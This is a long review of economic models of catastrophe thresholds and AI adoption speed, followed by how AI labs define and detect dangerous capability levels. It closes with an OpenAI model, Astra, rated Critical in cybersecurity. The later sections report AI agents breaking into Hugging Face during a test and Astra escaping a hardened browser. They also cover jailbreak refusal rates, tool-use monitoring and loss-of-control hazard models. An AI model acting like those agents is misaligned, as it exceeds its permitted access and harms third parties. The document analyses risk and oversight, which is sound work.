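| | Slow climb (legacy 12%) | Fast climb (legacy 34%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5 per unit of stock | Hold at 40 | Retreat to 25 over 15 years, return to 40 over the next 15, then hold |
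| Fixed loss of 120 | Hold at 40 | Go on to about 51, then hold |

Without a delay, both societies would hold at 40 whichever loss they faced.

The retreat in the upper row depends on the cost and benefit of giving up one unit for a year. Putting off a gain of 1 costs 0.03 in interest. If the catastrophe occurs during the year, the society avoids a loss of 5 but never gets the unit back, so it saves 4. The chance of that is 5% times the legacy, π. Retreating is therefore worthwhile when 0.05 × π × 4 is greater than 0.03, or when the legacy is above 15%. An earlier version of the paper, by Liski and Salanié (2023), gives the general formula for this minimum legacy, δν/(α(D′ − ν)).

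In the 2026 proposition for this linear case, the dividing line is higher, at 32% with these numbers. At that legacy, giving up a unit for ever becomes better than keeping it for ever, though a temporary cut is already worthwhile at a lower legacy. The slow society's legacy is below both figures, and the fast society's is above both.

In the lower row, the loss is the same wherever the catastrophe finds the society, so retreating is pointless. The remaining question is whether to go further. For a society with no legacy, the expected cost of the next unit is 0.625 × 120/60 = 1.25, more than the gain of 1. But another step does no extra harm if the catastrophe is already coming, so the cost is only 1.10 for the slow society and 0.82 for the fast one. The fast society keeps going until its cost rises to 1. (Both start above Q_E, which is 25 here, so the theorem doesn't formally cover them,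 but the same comparison determines what they should do.)

### Why a society may stop and later resume

When the fast society returns from 25 to 40, it only goes back to a level it has already tried. A society with a lower record may also go past that record. Suppose a third society has climbed to 20 in five years and faces the loss of 5 per unit. Its legacy is 18%, enough to justify a short retreat, but Q_E is about 24. It stops experimenting because an earlier step may have triggered the catastrophe. Once enough quiet years have made that unlikely, it climbs back to 20 and then continues towards 24.

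With a fixed loss, the planner stops once and does not resume. Each quiet year makes it more likely that the society has escaped the catastrophe, so it has more to lose from a new step. In the third society's case, the same evidence encourages a return.

Liski and Salanié show both patterns in a model of an epidemic, where too many infections may cause the health system to break down. In one simulation, the planner gives great weight to output. The target for infections is 300 if a breakdown is impossible, 110 if one is certain, and 50 if the planner knows that none has been triggered. Infections start at 32, and the planner lets them grow, stopping at a higher number if the initial legacy is larger. In another simulation, with more weight on deaths, infections start at 230. The planner imposes a complete lockdown if there is any positive legacy, and keeps it longer if the legacy is larger,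 but infections eventually return to 230 in every case.

Liski and Salanié also use the model to interpret the Nordic countries' responses to Covid-19. Sweden's lenient policy might reflect a belief that the catastrophe was already on its way, while the early lockdowns in Finland and Norway might reflect a belief that it was still avoidable. They suggest that similar differences in belief could lead otherwise similar countries to adopt very different climate policies.

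This interpretation does not fit their theorems well. When a large legacy makes a planner more lenient, a planner with a small legacy stops the rise in infections at a lower level but never reduces them. When the best policy includes a lockdown, a larger legacy makes the lockdown stricter. Neither theorem describes a case where a society with a small legacy locks down while an otherwise identical society with a large legacy stays open.

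### Does delay strengthen or weaken early precaution?

A delayed loss counts for less today, so any given step becomes more attractive. Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, describe the planner as living on "borrowed time".

For example, suppose a society starts at zero with no legacy, climbs at half a unit a year and faces a fixed loss of 60, with everything else as before. Without a delay, it stops at 40. With an average delay of 20 years, the effective loss falls to 37.5, which raises Q_E to 62.5. But by the time the society reaches that level, its own climb has created a legacy, and it continues to 72.5 out of fatalism. The delay therefore raises the stopping level by 32.5 units, 22.5 from borrowed time and 10 from fatalism.

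When the loss is 5 per unit of stock, the long-run level also rises, from about 17 without a delay to about 24 with one. So delay weakens long-run precaution in both examples. It can strengthen precaution in the short run, but only if the society has a substantial legacy and a lower stock would reduce the loss enough.

A larger legacy calls for more caution about the next step if D′ is greater than ρD, and less if it is smaller. When D′ is greater, preparing for a catastrophe that may be coming matters more than avoiding a new trigger. At level 40, D′ is 5 and ρD is 3.3 when the loss grows with the stock, so a larger legacy makes the planner more careful. With the fixed loss, D′ is 0 and ρD is 2, so a larger legacy makes the planner less careful.

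The fast society retreats because it wants to lose less if the catastrophe occurs. In the two-date example with research, the society held back instead because it would learn where the threshold was before deciding whether to cross. Liski and Salanié's planner gets no such warning. By waiting, the planner learns only whether past steps were harmless, and if one of them wasn't, the planner finds out only when the catastrophe occurs. What the society learns determines how long the retreat lasts. If it learned nothing from years without a catastrophe, it would have no reason to reverse the retreat.

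When a catastrophe would take very long to arrive, a government has less incentive to act and learns more slowly whether one is coming. With an average delay of 500 years and a discount rate of 3%, a future loss counts for about 6% of its size. If the level stays constant, the odds that a catastrophe is on its way take almost 350 years to halve, so a government would learn very little from a few decades without one.

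Liski and Salanié don't estimate a carbon price, so their results can't be compared directly with the jumps from the other climate models. Their toy climate model does give an idea of how much a planner might cut back if she knew that a catastrophe was coming. Suppose the catastrophe doubles the damage from each unit of carbon dioxide, 1% of the stock decays each year and the discount rate is 2%. Under the formula in the 2023 version, the target stock is then 43% lower if the average delay is 10 years, 29% lower if it is 50 and 12.5% lower if it is 200. Liski and Salanié suggest that detailed climate-economy models should estimate the legacy from the actual history of emissions.

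Liski and Salanié changed their conclusion about the effect of a rapid past increase. In the abstract of the 2019 version, they concluded that it leads to caution and to less experimentation in total. By 2026, they had concluded that a larger legacy leads to more experimentation when retreating does little good, and otherwise affects only the path to the long-run level. Only short-run caution remains from the original claim, and it applies only to losses that a retreat can reduce.

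### Noisy warnings and missing records

Before a catastrophe, a real government would probably get some evidence that the threshold had been crossed. In *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, Tankov and De Angelis study a planner who doesn't know how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before reaching a tipping point, and who can detect a crossing only through noisy measurements. The best climate policy depends on the remaining carbon budget and on how likely the planner thinks it is that the crossing has already happened. It alternates between strong and weak periods.

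Noisy measurements can lead a planner to change direction repeatedly, because they can raise the perceived risk as well as lower it. In Liski and Salanié's model, while the stock stays at or below its record, the legacy can only fall, so in their carbon-budget example the planner retreats once and returns once. Suppose instead that the slow society, with its legacy of 12%, gets a reading that is four times as likely if the threshold has been crossed as if it hasn't. Its estimate rises to about 35%, and if the loss grows with the stock, it should now start to retreat even though it has taken no new step. A few reassuring readings could reverse that decision.

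But Tankov and De Angelis also assume that people are reluctant to cut emissions before the tipping point and dislike the physical risks after it. The planner therefore has a reason to relax when a crossing seems unlikely and to act when it seems likely. This alternation is partly a response to fears that the damage has already begun, and it doesn't show that uncertainty justifies a large effort beforehand.

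The legacy also requires a reliable record of what earlier decision-makers did. Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, consider a society in which passing an unknown tipping point makes a catastrophe more likely. If decision-makers can observe past actions, they can reconstruct how the stock and beliefs have changed and follow the best path. If they can't, they act more cautiously than they would with a full record, because they remain too optimistic about their ability to delay the tipping point.

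## Economic models of how fast to adopt a possibly catastrophic AI

In economic models of dangerous AI, a planner usually chooses how quickly an economy adopts the technology, or how quickly a developer improves it, before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Waiting can lead to large losses in these models, because AI may bring much faster growth or cure people who would die during a delay.

### Waiting to see whether a disaster is possible

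Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, but nobody knows at the start whether it will. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance λ of striking in each short period, and some of the sectors that have switched by then can't switch back. The planner's belief μ that a disaster is coming falls as quiet years pass:

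dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

This is a hazard-rate model in which the hazard may not exist, as in Gerlagh and Liski's climate model. No level of capability triggers the disaster, and the speed of adoption changes neither how likely the disaster is nor how soon it is revealed. The planner slows adoption only so that fewer sectors are stuck with the technology if the disaster strikes, much as Liski and Salanié's planner retreats to lose less.

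If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. D is the damage after a disaster as a multiple of Q_N, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The left side is this year's gain from switching, and the right side is the chance of getting stuck this year multiplied by the lasting loss.

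In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability μ that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, twice the median extinction risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and the damage D ranges from 1 in the safest sector to 5 in the worst. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The planner switches the safest sectors first, then speeds up. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

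The more productive technology should spread more slowly because its faster growth shrinks the term ρ − g_N, which raises the present value of a permanent loss. At the example's discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth 71 times its first-year size, and one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times. Faster growth also makes success more valuable, but most of that value lies far in the future, so a short delay forfeits little of it.

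The result is fragile because 3.8% is close to 4%. Solving the rule for the worst sector gives an adoption time of 43 years for the slower technology and 59 for the faster one. With a discount rate of 5% and nothing else changed, the times are about 36 and 32 years, so the faster technology is fully adopted first. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that if the damage in a sector is smaller than the new technology's output there, faster growth speeds up adoption even at their own discount rate.

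The waits are also long because, in the model, both technologies start out equally productive, so switching in the first years gains almost nothing. If the new technology were twice as productive from the start, the wait for the worst sector would fall from 43 years to about 23.

Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and sectors may adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector can correct this, but a single tax can't change the order in which sectors adopt. If regulators can't set separate taxes, banning the technology in the most harmful sectors until a disaster has become unlikely can still be better than leaving firms alone.

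### Harms that show up only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns about harms just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) keeps the basic problem but assumes that people discover harms only by using AI.

His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption yields a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful and society adopts a share x in the first period, the planner finds out with probability x, so the planner can't learn of the harm without some adoption.

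Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt fully if the chance of harm is below 25% and not at all if it is higher. The table compares a planner below that threshold with one above it. "Lab learning" is Gans's name for learning without use. In this example, the lab has a 50% chance of detecting harm if there is any.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Can society undo adoption? | First-period adoption, no learning | Learning through use | Lab learning |
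|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 26% | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | No | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 26% | No | 0% | 47% | 0% |

(These figures come from maximising the payoffs in the January 2024 draft. Some of the draft's printed solutions don't follow from its own payoff equations.)

In the second row, a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good nevertheless adopts it everywhere. Adoption has an expected loss of 0.04 in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 74% chance that it isn't, in which case society gets the full benefit in the second period. If AI is harmful, society drops it.

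The third row, where adoption is permanent and the planner is fairly optimistic, is closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's case. In both papers, learning justifies caution, but the amount of caution differs enormously. A planner who can learn in the lab waits for the result, while one who can learn only through use has to adopt something to learn anything, and goes to 69% adoption.

The disagreement is about whether people can learn about a technology's harms without using it, and whether society can reverse what it has done. Acemoglu and Lensman think it reasonable to suppose that people can gradually recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, and they leave learning from early adoption to future work. Gans replies that lab tests can reveal direct effects but not what happens once millions of people change their behaviour. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless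 in a short test and still have broader effects later. In the version published in 2025, he still concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption.

Both can be right about different harms. Gans writes mostly about lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a government can observe and respond to. If the harm is extinction, nobody is left to learn from it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments, rather than full adoption, while the damage can still be limited.

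*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either good or bad, where scaling up is irreversible and information comes from both scaling and waiting. A firm chooses how fast to scale. It may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm or gain too much from success.

A regulator who wants protection against the worst case does best to cap how far the firm may scale in each period and to revise the cap as news arrives. The cap equals the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. A firm that scales more slowly than the cap allows does so because it values the option of stopping if bad news comes. Society benefits from that caution at least as much as the firm does, so the regulator never needs to push the firm to go faster.

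Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for a very wide range of ways the firm might learn, but they don't estimate a speed. If most learning comes from scaling, the cap could be quite loose.

### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) models a planner who weighs faster economic growth against a known risk of human extinction. The planner has nothing left to learn about the risk, so the best choice depends on how much people value extra consumption compared with staying alive.

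Suppose AI raises consumption by g a year and carries an extinction hazard h for as long as society uses it to grow. The planner can stop at any time and keep the consumption already gained. Running AI for T years then gives an expected value of

e^(−hT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u is the value of a year of life at a given level of consumption. The planner should stop when v, the value of a year of life divided by the value of a year's consumption, reaches g/h. With growth of 10% and a hazard of 1% a year, that means v = 10. Let v be 6 today.

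If utility is logarithmic, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. In this case v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then consumption is 55 times higher, and the planner has accepted a 33% chance of extinction.

If doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter instead of a half, the value of a year of life can never rise more than a sixth above today's, even with unlimited wealth. The planner then stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and an accumulated extinction risk of 4.4%.

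Health changes the answer again, because a longer life stays valuable as people get richer. Suppose society faces a single gamble at the start. If it succeeds, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%, and AI may also halve the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%. If people discount the future by 1% a year, the highest extinction risk worth accepting is as follows.

| Value of another dollar after consumption doubles | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
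|---|---|---|
| Half | 36% | 59% |
| A quarter | 5% | 29% |
| An eighth | 2% | 27% |

In the bottom row, hardly anything is left of the case for gambling on growth, yet the prospect of fewer deaths still justifies a risk above one in four. (The gamble assumes that people care only about their own lives. Extinction also removes future generations, which this calculation leaves out.)

The results also depend on how fast the economy would grow without AI. With logarithmic utility, the first figure would be 45% rather than 36% if it wouldn't grow at all. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, by Tom Houlden, adds growth without AI to the Jones model and finds that it weakens the case for accepting high risk. Houlden also lets society pause deployment to work on safety, and the results, as corrected in August 2025, include cases in which some pause is best.

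In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5% of output every year.

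This is an upper limit on spending because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If the same money removed only a fifth of the risk, the limit would be 1% of output. In the book-chapter version, Jones adds a formal model and finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even without counting future generations.

The two papers are compatible. In the first, a planner may accept a large risk because the alternative is to give up the benefits of AI. In the second, the planner can keep the benefits and spend money to lower the risk.

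### The case for going faster

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest model-based case for moving quickly. In response to the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die anyway, mostly within decades, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

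A simple calculation shows how strong the argument for launching can be. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, a successful launch would raise that to 1,000, and a failed one would kill everybody. Launching now gives more expected years of life than never launching if the risk of failure is below 96%. If later years are worth less, so that the value of a life rises only with the square root of its length, the limit is still 80%.

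Besides launching now or never, society can launch later, after more safety work. Suppose 0.8% of people die each year while they wait and the risk of failure starts at 20%. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk every year, the best launch date is eight years away. By then the risk has fallen to about 3.4%, and 6% of the people alive at the start have died. If safety work removes only 2% of the remaining risk every year, society should launch at once and accept the 20% risk, because the deaths during any year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety.

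Bostrom's models add discounting, a higher quality of life after success and diminishing value of extra years. He finds that it is still often worth accepting a high probability of catastrophe. Giving extra weight to the people who are worst off shortens the best timeline further. For many settings of the models, the best plan is to move quickly until the system is capable, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

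A late pause makes sense if safety researchers learn much more from the actual system than from weaker ones. During a long early pause, people continue to die while researchers learn less than they would later. Clark, summarizing the paper, adds that a pause at the very end is risky.

Another argument for speed doesn't depend on life extension. If the present state of the world is itself dangerous, society may be safer passing through it quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result that faster development can lower total risk over time in that case.

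Bostrom limits his argument to the interests of people who already exist. In his introduction to the online version, he says he set aside the question of how to minimise the risk of human extinction. In the discussion on *LessWrong*, he adds that he wouldn't call this stance correct or endorse it all things considered. A few more years of delay may deprive many existing people of their chance at a longer life, but would barely change how many people can live in the future. Someone who gives future people full weight would therefore accept further delay for much smaller gains in safety.

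In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the paper's acceleration of AI abhorrent under present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should accept even higher risks. Better safety techniques might lead such actors to deploy earlier rather than more safely.

### What a month of delay buys

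The value of waiting therefore depends on how much safety research achieves in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats that amount as the unknown in its model. In the model, a leading AI lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its systems more capable, and research that makes them safer. A regulator wants to keep the monthly hazard of a catastrophe below a ceiling, but also wants no advance to arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead.

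Gan separates two kinds of danger. State hazard builds up with every month that a system of a given capability exists. Step hazard comes from each further gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Without safety research, total hazard over the climb from capability 0 to capability 1 is

H = ∫ h(F) × (months spent per unit of capability at F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

where h is the state hazard at capability F and k is the step hazard. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so delay on its own makes things worse. It helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the extra time.

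The numbers in the model come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, AI that fully automates software engineering leads in 18 months to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. To stay below the ceiling, the lab has to cut the final system's state hazard by a factor of about 57. This takes at least 17.2 months even if all computing power goes to safety research, and the deadline allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both stay below the ceiling and meet the deadline.

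Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed figure. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so capability research that would have taken half of the lab's computing power a year earlier now takes only an eighth, and the lab can put the rest into safety. At 69% of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service and all of the value in the first two years.

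Safety research is already quite powerful in this scenario, because Gan derives its productivity from another AI Futures Project judgment, that strict safety rules could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The 75% is also far above other estimates, such as the medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites. A lower starting risk doesn't change the minimum productivity, however, because Gan scales the ceiling down with it.

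The model also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the lab does. Under the learn-first policy, customers get nothing for 30 months while computing power grows 32-fold, and a real lab would have to find investors willing to pay for that growth.

An early pause looks much better here than in Bostrom's paper. At the start, the systems are weak, and a year of waiting adds only about 0.02 to H. When development runs at full speed, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month just before the last milestone, so pausing there for a month would carry a risk of roughly 40%, even if all computing power went to safety research. But Bostrom's late pause comes before full deployment, and a system that few people can use may be far less dangerous than one already used throughout the economy. The best time for a pause therefore depends heavily on how well developers can contain a capable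 system while they study it.

The companion paper compares taking computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers keeps development on schedule but reduces their service in the meantime. Taking it from research makes customers wait longer for better systems and for the computing power that research will no longer need once development is complete. If that computing power can go straight to customers, taking it from them now sacrifices less. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, and the lab spends the extra safety effort early, a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%.

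### No calibrated model of a hidden capability level

A search found no calibrated model in which AI becomes catastrophic at a fixed but unknown level of capability. The uncertainty in the models above is about things other than such a threshold.

| Model | What the planner doesn't know | What brings news | What can't be undone | Form of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether a disaster is coming | Time | Adoption in some sectors | Yearly hazard, if there is one |
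| Gans | Whether AI is harmful | Use | Adoption, in one version | Neither hazard nor threshold |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Whether the technology is good or bad | Scaling and time | Scaling | Neither hazard nor threshold |
| Jones | Only whether luck will hold | Nothing | Extinction | Known hazard |
| Bostrom | Whether superintelligence will go well | Safety work lowers the risk | Catastrophe | Risk that falls with safety progress |
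| Gan | How productive safety research is | Nothing before the rule is fixed | Loss of control | Monthly hazard and a risk per step |

The nearest match is *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), in which an AI system jumps from a safe state to a severely misaligned one when a parameter passes a critical value. That parameter is random rather than chosen by a planner. In the companion paper, Gan mentions a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which developers race against an exogenous safety threshold.

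In Gan's division of the danger, a hidden capability threshold creates no state hazard if every level already reached is safe, so only new steps are dangerous. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between today's capability and twice that level. Raising capability by half then carries a 50% risk, whether it takes one year or ten. Going more slowly is safer only if people use the extra time to find the threshold before they reach it, or to make crossing it less harmful.

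## How AI developers set and detect dangerous capability levels

AI companies test models for dangerous abilities before release. The capability thresholds in their safety policies are levels the companies have chosen, unlike the hidden thresholds that economists model. When a model crosses one, the policy requires stronger safeguards, but the crossing itself need not cause harm. Similarly, a town might close its floodgates when the river reaches a mark on a bridge, without believing that the first house floods at exactly that height.

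A developer can set a capability threshold too high, so that a model could cause harm before safeguards are in place, or so low that it repeatedly triggers safeguards that aren't needed. The level at which a model becomes dangerous also depends on how good the safeguards are. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a similar point. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test a model, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, there may be no single capability level at which catastrophe begins.

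### Where the lines are

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability could create new routes. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

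In cybersecurity, the High and Critical thresholds both refer to zero-days, which are flaws that a system's defenders don't yet know about. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can develop working remote zero-day attacks against well-defended systems, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A Critical model can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems with no human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The definitions give no numerical boundary between "well-defended" and "hardened" and don't specify how many systems count as "many".

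Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a numerical threshold for AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two conditions. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' abilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

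Companies test their models at intervals, so a model can reach a dangerous capability level between two tests. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, therefore required a test at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. It set the pass mark on its early-warning tests low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered such a warning for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the dangerous level.

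A margin of this kind gives less warning when progress speeds up. A sixfold margin gives about nine months' warning if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, but less than five months if it grows a hundredfold a year.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a rule, adopted in late 2025, to plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach its High capability level in cybersecurity. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model can move from research to use by its employees, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic assesses new models in documents called system cards and assesses risk more broadly in periodic Risk Reports.

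### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's Astra model shows how crossing a capability threshold works in practice. The company announced its doubts in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), described its pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave its conclusion in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July, before these announcements.

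| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or decided | What it paused or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| February | It treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time | No pause; the model goes out with safeguards |
| July | Its agents break into Hugging Face during a cyber test that doesn't involve Astra | It stops research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then clears them one by one; it later pauses some training for two weeks |
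| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | It stops internal Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Its evidence on Astra is still preliminary | Its largest planned training run stays on hold, as does much other Astra work |
| 28 August | New safety requirements are in place for the large run | It restarts that run |
| 1 September | It names Astra Critical | Some smaller experimental runs stay on hold |

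OpenAI ran the decisive tests only in the few days before 7 August and reached its conclusion the night before it published. It then took another 25 days to decide that Astra was Critical. OpenAI began its precautions when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so "cannot rule out" served as a safety margin, although nobody had set a numerical one.

The margin covered Astra's release much better than its development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, but Astra was already in training when test results caused alarm. Some of its development must therefore have taken place before OpenAI knew how strict the safeguards should be. This is hard to avoid, because testers can't measure an ability that the model doesn't have yet.

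It is also hard to say how much the threshold contributed to the two-week training pause, which followed the break-in. OpenAI gives both the break-in and the doubts about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The doubts clearly led to some measures of their own. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, rather than only in training and tests. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity.

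The evidence for the verdict came from benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score is limited evidence because the model may have seen the answers in training, and because the test can't measure ability beyond its hardest tasks. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

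These results are impressive, but the published examples cover one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to use its judgement to decide whether the definition was met, and in this case it chose the more cautious answer.

OpenAI did not have a complete plan ready for a model with Critical capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to them. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI was still defining some of its new security requirements and had only started to put them in place.

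OpenAI also released Astra despite its Critical rating, because it concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help that used tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

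### One model and two weapons lines

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. Developers can't reasonably test for these capabilities by having someone build a weapon, so they use indirect tests. They check whether a model knows the difficult steps, compare people who have the model with people who don't, and ask specialists how much its answers would help a real attempt.

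Specialists can compare a model's answers about a known weapon with what past programmes did. They have no such record for a novel weapon, so they have to judge whether an idea would work without being able to try it. A finding that a model has not reached the threshold for novel weapons therefore rests on weaker evidence than its wording suggests.

The cost of safeguards can also explain why a company treats one capability threshold as reached on uncertain evidence but not another. Suppose one set of safeguards costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 if the model has the ability. Those safeguards are worth adopting if the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 2%. If a stricter set costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100, the chance has to exceed 20%. A developer who puts the chance at 10% in both cases should adopt the first set but not the second. Anthropic may not reason this way, but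 when it treats a threshold as reached, it is making a decision about safeguards as well as a claim about the model.

The answer also depends on where the company sets the threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A finding in September that a model has not reached a threshold is therefore hard to compare with one from a year earlier.

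### When tests run out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An eye chart has a similar limit, since an optician can't use it to tell good sight from excellent sight once a patient can read the bottom row.

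Anthropic's AI research threshold is harder still to measure because it refers to a rate of progress, which one strong result can't establish, so evidence has to build up over months. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic working on the problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models have improved on a combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold is 2, so even this unusually close study doesn't establish whether the company has crossed it.

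Other measures give very different results. Employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive. They may be overestimating, but both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would be only about twice as fast.

The official position shifted several times in a few months. In August, Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from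 Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

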